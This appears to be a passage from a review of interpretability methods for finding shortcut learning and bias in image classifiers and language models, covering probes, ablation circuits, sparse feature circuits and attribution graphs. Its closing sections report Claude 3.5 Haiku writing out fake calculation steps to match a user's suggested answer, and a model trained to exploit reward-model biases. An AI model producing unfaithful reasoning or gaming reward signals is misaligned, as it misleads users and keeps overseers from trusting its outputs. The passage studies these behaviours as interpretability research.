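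They acknowledge that a bias in the data may not affect the model, that the model may have other biases, and that the method with the highest recall is not necessarily the best. They also adapted TCAV and the autoencoder to a task for which neither was designed. They justify the benchmark by arguing that an explanation method should recover at least some of the biases in the data. That is a reasonable minimum, but the counting program would also meet it.

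### Strong and weak biases

The five most biased concepts are also likely to be the easiest to find. To see how detection changes with the strength of a bias, researchers need many networks trained on data with different amounts of it. For *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026) trained and evaluated more than 127,000 networks, some to classify faces by gender, using 72,000 photographs, and others to classify coloured digits. They looked for signs of bias in three places inside each network.

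Their first measure, SpaceBias, uses the representation just before the final classification layer. It describes how images relate to their neighbours there and compares the results for different groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_a(t) − F_b(t)|, over all values t

Here F_a(t) is the share of group a with a value of t or less. ActivationBias compares how strongly the network's filters respond to each group, because groups with few training images tend to produce weaker activations in the last convolutional layers. WeightBias trains a second network to recognise patterns of bias in the first network's weights, and needs no images.

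As the training data approached balance, the differences inside the networks and the success of detection both declined smoothly. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists figures for the coloured digits in the study by Serna and colleagues. Recall was 100% when one colour made up 99%, 90% or 80% of the training data, and 86% when it made up 60%. The detector wrongly flagged 5% of networks trained on balanced data. These figures are secondhand, but they fit the general finding. They don't cover shares between 60% and 33%, the share of each colour when all three are equally common.

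If 80% of every digit's images are red, however, red is no clue to the digit, so colour and digit are not spuriously correlated. An earlier experiment by Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021), in *IFBiD*, is closer to the problem of snow and wolves. They gave each digit its own typical colour and varied how closely the images kept to it. The closer the images kept to it, the more reliably colour indicated the digit. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on their training images, but they did much worse when the colours were random.

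| Strength of the colour bias | Variance of the colours | Average accuracy on randomly coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.05 | 84.2% |
| Low | 0.04 | 74.6% |
| High | 0.03 | 61.0% |
| Very high | 0.02 | 44.5% |

The detector, which read only the weights, distinguished "very high" from "very low" with more than 99% accuracy. Across all four levels, its accuracy fell to about 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Even the networks in the "very low" group had learned from data in which each digit had a typical colour. The 99% figure therefore shows that the detector can separate a strong bias from a weak one, but not how often it would wrongly flag a network with no colour bias.

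Small differences are a similar problem for measures based on activations. *InsideBias* (2020), the forerunner of ActivationBias, compares activations for three groups of faces by dividing the lowest group's value by the highest. This ratio was 0.93 for an unbiased VGG network and 0.69 to 0.83 for three biased ones, but two of three biased ResNets scored 0.90. A cut-off of 0.88 would catch every biased VGG network but miss both of these ResNets.

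None of these measures replaces a graph. SpaceBias and ActivationBias need images sorted into the relevant groups, and a detector like WeightBias needs many example networks with the kind of bias it is meant to recognise. The 2021 version also required every network to have exactly the same architecture.

The size of the image collection limits what a probe can detect as well. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studies this problem in six language models and derives a detection threshold that depends on the number of examples. It also predicts how a probe's score varies when there is nothing to detect. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random example without it. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation given by a common formula:

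√( (n + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋) )

Here n is the number of examples, of which n₊ have the attribute and n₋ do not. With 20 forest pictures among 200 new images, the standard deviation is 0.068, so a useless probe would usually score between 0.37 and 0.63. With 200 forest pictures among 2,000 images, the range narrows to 0.46–0.54. In the smaller collection, an analyst could not distinguish a score of 0.58 from chance.

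### Testing for hits and false alarms

A more informative benchmark would include networks that don't have the bias. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) does this with two medical datasets and one of dog breeds, comparing models trained on data with a planted spurious signal to normal models. It separately measures detection of a signal the analyst knows about, detection that something is wrong when the signal is unknown, and false alarms.

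The paper concludes that explanations can reveal that a model relies on a visible signal if the analyst already knows what to look for. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an input were prone to false alarms. Concept-based methods required the analyst to name the spurious concept and test it against the right class.

Researchers could apply this design to wolves and huskies by pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds. They would train 20 networks with snow in 95% of wolf pictures and 5% of husky pictures, and another 20 with snow in half the pictures of each class. Before testing any graph, they should change the backgrounds and measure how the networks respond, because a network trained on biased data may not have learned to rely on the snow.

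Each method would then receive the 40 networks and one shared set of images, with snow in half the images of each class, but not the training data. A program that only counts concepts in the images would give the same answer for every network, so it could no longer score well.

BAGEL might do poorly on this test. Half of each class's images contain snow, so if a layer encodes snow clearly and separately from the animal, the mean probe output for snow will be about 0.5 for both wolves and huskies, whether or not later layers use snow to identify wolves. The mean will also be about 0.5 if the layer doesn't encode snow at all. The classes' means could differ if the layer mixed snow and wolf features so thoroughly that the probe confused them, but BAGEL would miss a shortcut that used a clear, separate snow feature.

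The table shows invented results for four procedures, assuming that all 20 networks in the first group rely on snow and none in the second do.

| Procedure | Flags snow in networks that rely on it | Flags snow in networks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Names every concept | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Counts concepts in the shared images | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Method with a high threshold | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
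| Method with a low threshold | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

If recall were the only measure, naming every concept would score best. The choice between the two thresholds depends on how common the shortcut is. If 10 of 100 networks rely on snow, the high threshold would flag, on average, 6 of them and 4.5 of the other 90, so 57% of its warnings would be right. The low threshold would flag 9 of them and 40.5 of the others, so only 18% would be right. An auditor might still prefer the low threshold if checking a warning takes little effort and missing a shortcut is dangerous.

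Twenty networks per group would give only a rough estimate, since a hit rate of 12 out of 20 has a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. Researchers should also choose the layer and the threshold on separate networks, or they will repeat the problem of the best block. Repeating the test with snow in 80%, 65% and 55% of wolf pictures, and correspondingly fewer husky pictures, would show how weak a bias each method can find. Planting a signal missing from the concept list, such as a compression pattern, would test whether the method can reveal anything unexpected.

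Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, provide a recent example that includes unbiased networks. Like CRAFT, their method breaks a layer's activations into recurring patterns. For each image the network got wrong, it calculates a small change to the activations that would push the prediction towards the right answer, then checks which patterns the change switches on or off. If a waterbird on land looks like a landbird to the network, for example, the correction might add a pattern for water. The score for pattern k and class y is:

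S(y, k) = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN measures how consistently the correction switches the pattern on in images that belong to the class but that the network missed. E_FP measures how consistently it switches the pattern off in images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. A high score suggests that the network uses the pattern as evidence for the class even when it is misleading.

On coloured digits, Vitry and colleagues found patterns aligned with colour in the biased networks but none in the unbiased ones. No pattern in an unbiased network scored above 0.7. But they flag any pattern that scores above 0.55, so unbiased networks could still produce false alarms with scores between 0.55 and 0.7. They acknowledge that raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make the method less sensitive.

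The method also worked on Waterbirds, where high-scoring patterns mostly showed the background. On the celebrity faces, the flagged patterns had a weak average correlation of 0.163 with gender, compared with 0.124 for other pairs of patterns and attributes. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their way of splitting up activations may not capture something as complex as gender. The networks may also have been using a related feature that nobody had labelled, in which case a real discovery would score as an error on a benchmark based on the gender labels.

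## Does a concept in the graph affect the prediction?

A network can encode a concept without using it, as two very small networks show. Suppose both have a layer that outputs two numbers for each picture. The number for shape is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky, and the number for snow is 1 if the picture contains snow and 0 if it doesn't. The networks differ only in how they turn these numbers into a wolf score:

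network A: wolf score = 4 × shape + 0 × snow

network B: wolf score = 1 × shape + 3 × snow

A probe detects snow perfectly in both networks, so BAGEL, which relies on probes, would draw the same edge between "wolf" and "snow" for each. But if someone edits snow into a picture of a husky, A's wolf score stays at 0 while B's rises from 0 to 3, so only B has learned a shortcut. The networks differ only in their output weights, which a probe does not use.

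Network A is realistic. Many image classifiers start from a network trained on ImageNet, where snow helps to identify snowploughs and snowmobiles. Further training on wolves and huskies may not remove the network's information about snow, even if the new classifier does not use it.

Telling A from B requires a test that involves the class score. An analyst can calculate how sensitive the score is to a concept, switch off components, edit the pictures, or repair the network and check the accuracy for each group. These tests are listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

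### Sensitivity of the class score

TCAV takes the least work. It measures sensitivity as the slope of the class score f at the activations h(x), taken along the direction v that a probe has learned for the concept:

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If v points only along the snow number, S is 0 for every picture in network A and 3 for every picture in network B, so the test distinguishes the two networks.

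Probes rarely find such a clean direction. Suppose the layer's snow number has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Snow is much more common with wolves in the invented dataset, so shape helps predict snow. A least-squares probe would give shape a weight of 0.47 and the snow number a weight of 0.33. Moving along this direction raises network A's wolf score at a rate of 4 × 0.47, or about 1.9, for every picture. Snow would therefore get the highest possible TCAV score, even though network A doesn't use it. Training the probe on pictures with snow in half of each class would solve this, because shape would no longer help predict snow and its weight would drop to zero.

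TCAV also measures only the effects of very small changes, and it counts the sign of each effect but not its size. If a network's response levels off once a picture contains a little snow, S could be near zero for snowy pictures even though removing the snow would change the prediction.

### Switching off components

Ablation makes a larger change and measures what happens. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use it to build a component graph for a single image. Their method starts from the channels whose activation for that image is in the top 1% of all images. It sets one of these channels, u, to zero and records how far each channel v in the next layer falls:

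drop(u → v) = max(0, activation of v − activation of v with u switched off)

sensitivity(u → v) = drop(u → v) / Σ drop(u → w), summed over all channels w in the next layer

If three channels fall by 6, 3 and 1 and a fourth rises by 2, their sensitivities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The graph therefore leaves out suppression, as in Summit.

An edge also has to pass a test of meaning. The method compares the images that activate each channel most, X_u and X_v:

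overlap(u → v) = |X_u ∩ X_v| / |X_u|

The method keeps an edge if the sensitivity is unusually large for that layer and the overlap is above average. It then repeats the procedure from each newly connected channel until no more edges qualify. Each starting channel gives one circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including one for the sky behind the scoreboard, one for flags and one for a clock.

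Kwon and colleagues added the overlap test to remove connections between channels with unrelated meanings. This makes the circuits easier to interpret, but it may remove the connections an analyst most wants to see. If a channel for a metal token strongly affects a channel for diseased lungs, and the two share few images, the method would discard the connection even though the influence is real. A list of edges with high sensitivity and low overlap would help anyone looking for shortcuts.

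To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues switched off the channels in them and measured the class score for 100 random ImageNet pictures. They compared these scores with the scores after switching off the same number of channels, chosen either at random or only from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing switched off | Random channels off | Channels outside the circuits off | Channels in the circuits off |
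|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

The circuits contain channels that affect the prediction, although the effect in MobileNetV3 is much smaller. The result also holds for vision transformers, which divide a picture into squares and pass information between them through units called attention heads. In these networks, switching off the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while switching off random components lowered it only to 72.76%.

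However, the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Circuits start from channels that are unusually active for the picture, while many random channels output little, so switching them off would hardly affect the prediction. A fairer control would switch off equally active channels outside the circuits. The totals also don't show which concept affected the prediction. To find out whether the network relies on sky to recognise scoreboards, an analyst would have to switch off the sky circuit alone.

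Kwon and colleagues did something similar in a case study of a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 had classified as a soccer ball. They extracted the circuits from the last block of layers, then either set each circuit's channels to zero or doubled them. The schipperke score rose most when they switched off a circuit whose example images resembled soccer balls, and when they doubled one whose examples showed black objects and schipperkes. This is good evidence about what influenced the mistake, but establishing a shortcut would take more photographs, for example to show that the same circuit causes errors whenever a dog is on a certain kind of lawn.

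Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to rate the circuits. The average ratings out of 5 were 3.65 for relevance to the picture, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for capturing what several pictures had in common. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits showed more meaningful and diverse concepts than an earlier method, VCC. They suggest that relevance was rated lowest because some circuits represent the background. Those circuits are the most useful for finding spurious correlations, so a low relevance rating is not necessarily a fault. The ratings measure whether the circuits look sensible to people, not whether the network depends on them.

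### Editing the picture

Switching off a channel removes everything it responds to, and can put the network in a state that no real picture would produce. Changing the picture avoids both problems. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained ResNet18 on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on the unusual background. They then tested it on the same birds pasted onto both water and land.

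| Training images with the unusual background | Waterbirds on water | Same waterbirds on land | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 84% | −1 |
| 25% | 90% | 74% | 16 |
| 5% | 91% | 46% | 45 |
| 0% | 94% | 22% | 72 |

Because the birds are identical, the differences measure reliance on the background almost directly. When 5% of the training birds are on the unusual background, accuracy on land is more than twice what it is when none are. Even the network trained without any waterbirds on land classified 22% of them correctly, so it had learned something about the birds themselves.

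Le and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs of moles. In the training data, coloured calibration patches appeared in 47% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. ResNet18 correctly classified 57% of the malignant test images without patches but only 37% after the researchers inserted patches, so this shortcut could lead it to miss a patient's cancer.

As with painted snow, the edit needs a control. A pasted patch has sharp edges and covers some skin, so an analyst could also paste in a plain grey patch of the same size. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the colours would not be the cause.

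### Repair followed by accuracy on each group

If an analyst has correctly identified the components behind a shortcut, weakening them should improve accuracy on the groups that the shortcut harms. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, turned this idea into a debugging tool. For every misclassified image, it looks for the smallest change ω to the last layer's activations h that would give the right answer y:

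minimise: classification error of (h + ω) for y + 0.1 |ω|₁ + 0.01 |ω|₂

The penalties keep most entries of ω close to zero, so only a few neurons stand out. The tool ranks neurons by how often their change is among the five largest for an image. It then generates a synthetic picture of what each neuron responds to in a given class, using CLIP to keep the picture recognisable. The analyst uses these pictures to choose the neurons that seem to represent something irrelevant.

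Ju and colleagues repair the network by retraining its output layer with a penalty that pushes p/p′ towards 1, where p is the probability of the class and p′ is its probability with the chosen neuron switched off. The neuron can remain active, but it should no longer favour that class over the others.

On Waterbirds, the researchers viewed visualisations for 30 of ResNet50's 2,048 neurons and chose six that seemed to show water or forest. Constraining these six raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.04% to 68.38%, while average accuracy fell slightly, from 91.73% to 91.35%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, which has 642 test images, the gain is 15 more images classified correctly. Worst-group accuracy reached 72.43% when the researchers also chose the saved version of the network with the best accuracy on its worst class, but they did not apply that selection to the original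 network. DISC, a method that uses an extra collection of concept images, reached 83.64%.

The six neurons may well have detected water and forest, but most of the network's reliance on the background seems to have remained. A comparison with six randomly chosen neurons would show whether even the small gain was due to the diagnosis.

The results were better for planted biases. Ju and colleagues trained classifiers on animal pictures in which, for example, every dog appeared with a chair, and tested them on dogs without chairs. Their edits improved accuracy in all five such experiments, by 2.65 to 23.29 percentage points. In the experiment that planted sand in the pictures of birds, the edit raised accuracy by 19.27 points but did not remove the shortcut. A separate diagnostic tool still ranked sand among the three main causes of error 89% of the time, compared with 94% before the edit.

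### Shortcuts that share neurons with legitimate features

Le and colleagues' analysis helps explain why removing a few neurons often achieves little. They give each neuron in the last layer before the output a spurious score, or s-score. For each image, they use GradCAM to produce a heat map of the areas that affect the neuron, and keep only the strongest areas. The s-score is the share of these areas that falls on the spurious feature, averaged over 50 images. A neuron whose strongest areas always fall on the coloured patch scores close to 1.

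In ResNet18, the scores on the mole images ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons with low scores consistently focused on the mole, and those with high scores on the patch. Neurons with scores in between focused on one or the other depending on the image. Le and colleagues cut the output connections of every neuron that scored above 0.7. This raised accuracy on malignant moles with patches only from 37% to 40%, so the neurons that most resembled patch detectors accounted for little of the shortcut.

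Another repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the output layer, using data with equal numbers of images from each group. It raised accuracy on the same group to 71%, although the neurons that the new output layer used had almost the same average s-score as before. The neurons still carried information about patches, but the output layer combined it differently. So a successful repair is strong evidence that a shortcut was harming a group, but weak evidence about which components were responsible.

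The overlap extends to earlier layers. Le and colleagues pruned ResNet18's weights using only training images without patches, which should remove connections useful only for detecting patches. Afterwards, adding a patch to a picture made little difference to accuracy. But accuracy on malignant moles without patches fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the removed connections had also helped recognise cancer.

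Vision transformers mix the two kinds of information more thoroughly. The table compares ResNet18 with the transformer ViT-B/16 on the mole images.

| | ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average s-score | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy on malignant moles with patches | 37% | 16% |
| Average s-score after DFR | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy on that group after DFR | 71% | 76% |

ViT-B/16 was much worse on the affected group even though its neurons had lower s-scores. An analyst searching it for patch detectors would find few and might wrongly conclude that it had no shortcut. Le and colleagues examined a square of the picture that showed part of a mole and found that several attention heads in the tenth of the network's twelve layers were drawing information from the coloured patch, which may help explain the result.

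In a component graph of such a network, each node could encode part of the shortcut without looking suspicious. The s-score may exaggerate the mixing because heat maps are imprecise, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that this imprecision could explain some of the middling scores. The pruning result doesn't depend on heat maps, but they ran that experiment only on a convolutional network.

### Auditing correlated concepts together

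As the ConceptTracer example showed, a tool that scores each concept separately can link snow to a channel that detects only wolves. If the tool measures snow and the animal class together, snow doesn't help predict the channel's activation once we know the animal.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, apply this reasoning to whole layers and long lists of concepts. They put the concept labels and the true class in one table, C, and the layer's activations in another, H. ICON looks for a mixture of activations and a mixture of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

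maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), where u and v have length 1

It subtracts what this pair explains and searches again, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. It then divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight in v goes first and takes everything it can explain. The next takes only what is left, and so on. The final shares satisfy

Σ importance(c) + unexplained = 1

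with the sum running over all the concepts and the class. The unexplained part is useful in itself, because a large value warns the analyst that the list may be missing something or that the layer encodes a concept in a way that a linear method cannot detect.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on pictures of moles by inserting an artificial microscope lens into a chosen share of the melanoma pictures. They first audited a network that had never seen the lens in training, so the lens's importance in the last layers should be zero. They made the lens increasingly common in the melanoma pictures used for the audit, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts and classes, while ICON's score stayed below 1%.

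They then used one fixed set of images to audit ten networks, which had been trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma pictures. The lens's ICON share in the class scores rose from about 0% to 43%. Both a clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures encoded it in their early layers, since it was visible in the pictures. It faded in the later layers of the clean network but persisted to the output of the other. Following a concept through the layers gives a better indication of whether a network uses it than measuring its strength in any one layer.

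ICON's shares do not measure how much harm a shortcut does. The lens had a share of 43%, but removing it from the test pictures lowered the balanced accuracy of the most affected network by only 7.0 percentage points. The network could still recognise many melanomas without the lens.

Rane and colleagues trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge, using brain scans. It was 60.0% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A probe gave high scores to the participants' sex, their drinking and several health measures, while ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. To check ICON's diagnosis, the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. About two-thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing had therefore depended on that correlation.

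ICON avoids false alarms by giving shared variance to the strongest concept, but this can hide another concept that the network uses. Suppose a channel responds equally to wolves and snow when both are measured on the same scale. In the invented dataset, their correlation is 0.70, so either one alone explains 85% of the channel's variance. ICON would give 85% to whichever had the slightly larger weight and 15% to the other, and a small change in the images could swap those shares. If a concept with a low share is closely correlated with one that has a high share, the low share is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is unused.

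The method is also observational, since it changes neither the network nor the pictures. Rane and colleagues recommend following it with targeted tests.

### Edges that separate causes from correlations

In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, Robeer, Bex and colleagues (2023) try to show the difference between causes and correlations in the graph itself. They adapt a method that Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser developed for image classifiers. The method builds a graph whose nodes are the network's output and features that people can understand, and uses independence tests to determine the edges.

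Network A from the start of this section illustrates the idea. It predicts "wolf" for 90 of the 110 pictures with snow (82%) but only 10 of the 90 without it (11%), so snow and the prediction are strongly associated. Among pictures of wolves, however, it predicts "wolf" every time, with or without snow. Snow and the prediction are independent once we know the shape, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them. For the remaining edges, it uses the pattern of independence to work out as many directions as it can:

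| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → output | The feature affects the output |
| feature ↔ output | Something hidden affects both |
| feature ◦→ output | Either of these, or both |

If the analyst had left shape off the list, the algorithm would keep an edge for snow. That edge would be of the third kind, which correctly leaves open whether snow affects the prediction.

Robeer and colleagues applied the method to a language model trained to classify Reddit comments by sentiment, using 24 features such as comment length, the presence of emojis and the number of words associated with joy. In the graph for positive comments, joyful words and the average pleasantness of the words had arrows to the output. Emojis had a double-headed arrow, which suggests that the classifier responds to something that tends to accompany emojis rather than to the emojis themselves.

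These conclusions assume that the true causal graph has no loops, that independence in the data reflects a missing connection rather than two effects cancelling out, and that the statistical tests are right. The researchers grouped continuous features into ten ranges, which could obscure a real relationship. The method does not assume that the list contains every common cause, so it suits shortcuts better than many alternatives. The prediction cannot cause the text's features, because the text is fixed before the prediction is made.

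To check whether the features were informative enough, Robeer and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the network's output from them. Its F1 score was 59.80% for positive comments but only 3.48% for ambiguous ones, so a graph for ambiguous comments would reveal little. They also redrew each graph from random subsets of the data and found about 99% agreement. But this comparison checks only whether an edge exists and ignores its arrowheads. It also counts as agreement any pair with no edge in either graph, and such pairs make up much of a sparse graph. The 99% agreement therefore does not show that the method can reliably tell a cause from a correlation.

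If the double-headed arrow is right, adding emojis to comments should not change the predictions. Robeer and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, and suggest replacing female names with male ones as another example.

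## Can such graphs expose shortcuts in language models?

Robeer and colleagues supplied the 24 text features in their causal graph, so the graph could not show a cue that nobody had listed. Other graphs of language models take their nodes from inside the model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position.

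Neurons in these models tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use the features of a sparse autoencoder as nodes instead. The autoencoder rewrites the activations x at one position as

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given text. The term b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most. If these all contain "she" or "her", the label might be "feminine pronouns". As with a channel's top image patches, the strongest examples may show only part of what the feature responds to.

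### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build component graphs from such features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The analyst first chooses a number m to explain. For a question of grammar, m might be log P("are") − log P("is"). The effect of a node is the change in m when its activation a takes another value a′:

effect = m(with a set to a′) − m(unchanged)

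For a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", a′ is the node's activation in the second text. For a single text, a′ is zero, so the effect is that of ablating the node.

Running the model again for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from slopes. The simplest estimate multiplies the slope of m at the current activation by the change in activation, but it fails where m levels off. Suppose m rises in step with a feature's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero, although switching the feature off would lower m by 1. Marks and colleagues instead average the slope at ten points between the current activation and the new one. In this example the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct effect, −1.

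They keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold and estimate the edges in a similar way. For an edge from feature u to a later feature d:

edge effect = (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

For example, a "she" feature might have an activation of 2. Each unit of that activation might add 0.5 to a "nursing" feature, and each unit of "nursing" might add 0.3 to a nurse score. Switching off "she" would then lower the score by 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3 through the edge between the two features. If "nursing" had no effect on the score, this edge would have a weight of zero, but Summit and the other component graphs for image networks would still include it.

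Error nodes in the graph represent the 1% to 15% of the variance that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. An analyst can see how much these nodes contribute but can't interpret them.

To test the circuits, Marks and colleagues fixed everything outside them at average values and measured how well the model still matched verbs to their subjects. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of its performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison somewhat favours the feature circuits, because a single error node can carry a lot of information. The researchers also annotated a circuit by hand for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". It had 86 nodes and explained only 21% of the performance, so a graph small enough to read can leave out most of what the model does.

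### SHIFT: removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used their circuits to repair a linear classifier with a planted bias. The classifier, built on top of Pythia-70M, sorted short biographies into professors and nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Methods such as group DRO could not have helped, because the data contained no male nurses or female professors.

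Their procedure, SHIFT, has a person read the circuit and switch off the features that are irrelevant to the task. The researchers assessed the 67 features in this classifier's circuit themselves. For each feature, they read the passages from a general text collection that activated it most, and checked which tokens became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

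The table gives results on a dataset with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
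| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and further training, the figures were about 95% and 91%. This improvement is much larger than the one NeuroInspect achieved on Waterbirds by constraining six neurons. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

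The researchers argue that their judgements were highly informative because SHIFT matched the accuracy of removing the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender. But any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 must share at least 43, and two random selections would share about 45, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the judgements were good. The worst-group figures, 76.0% against 62.9%, are better evidence. A useful control would be to switch off 55 of the 67 features at random, which would remove about ten of the 12 they kept.

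Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. In this experiment, however, the people judging the features had built the gender correlation into the data themselves. The result shows that features can separate gender from profession well enough to remove the gender signal, but it does not show that someone who had never thought of gender would have noticed the correlation.

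### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic applied a related method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the results attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, but these differ from Summit's graphs of the same name. Each of Anthropic's graphs explains why the model produced a particular token for a particular prompt.

The researchers first train a replacement model, in which more interpretable features take over the work of the MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, while these features imitate what the layer does to its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

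ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over the layers k up to ℓ

Here a_k denotes the feature activations at layer k, W_(k→ℓ) the weights from those features to layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ the imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

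To study one prompt, they add error nodes that make up the difference between the two models. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and hold them fixed. The edge from feature s to feature t then has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "capital" and −1 from another feature, its input is 4. Unlike Summit, the graph can show suppression, as long as both features are active.

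Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along every path. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the output, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score for "Texas". The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges when calculating these shares. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the pruned graph accounts for. For one acronym prompt, the default settings left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

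The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts might become one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

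*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". To check this path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku itself and activated "California" features instead, which changed the answer to Sacramento.

### Cues that the graphs exposed

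One of the graphs of Haiku showed the model using a cue it should have ignored, the user's suggested answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8 and wrote out its steps as if it had calculated this. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggested answer changed Haiku's value for the cosine to match.

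This is good evidence that the model relied on the hint, because the researchers changed both the features and the text. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they already had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also does not show why the model attended to the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One planted bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed a weak route to this answer through features for reward-model biases and a stronger one from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. The stronger route resembles a shortcut from "recipe" to "chocolate". The weaker route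 also affected the answer, since strongly suppressing the bias features changed it to "vegetables".

One of the bias features was active in all 100 test conversations but in only one of the 100 texts without a conversation format. The others were active in between 19% and 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the other texts. The model had also learned about adding a verse about the poem itself after a requested poem, but had never been directly trained to do it. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this extra verse from about 48% to 12%. As with SHIFT, the researchers knew about the biases before they looked for them.

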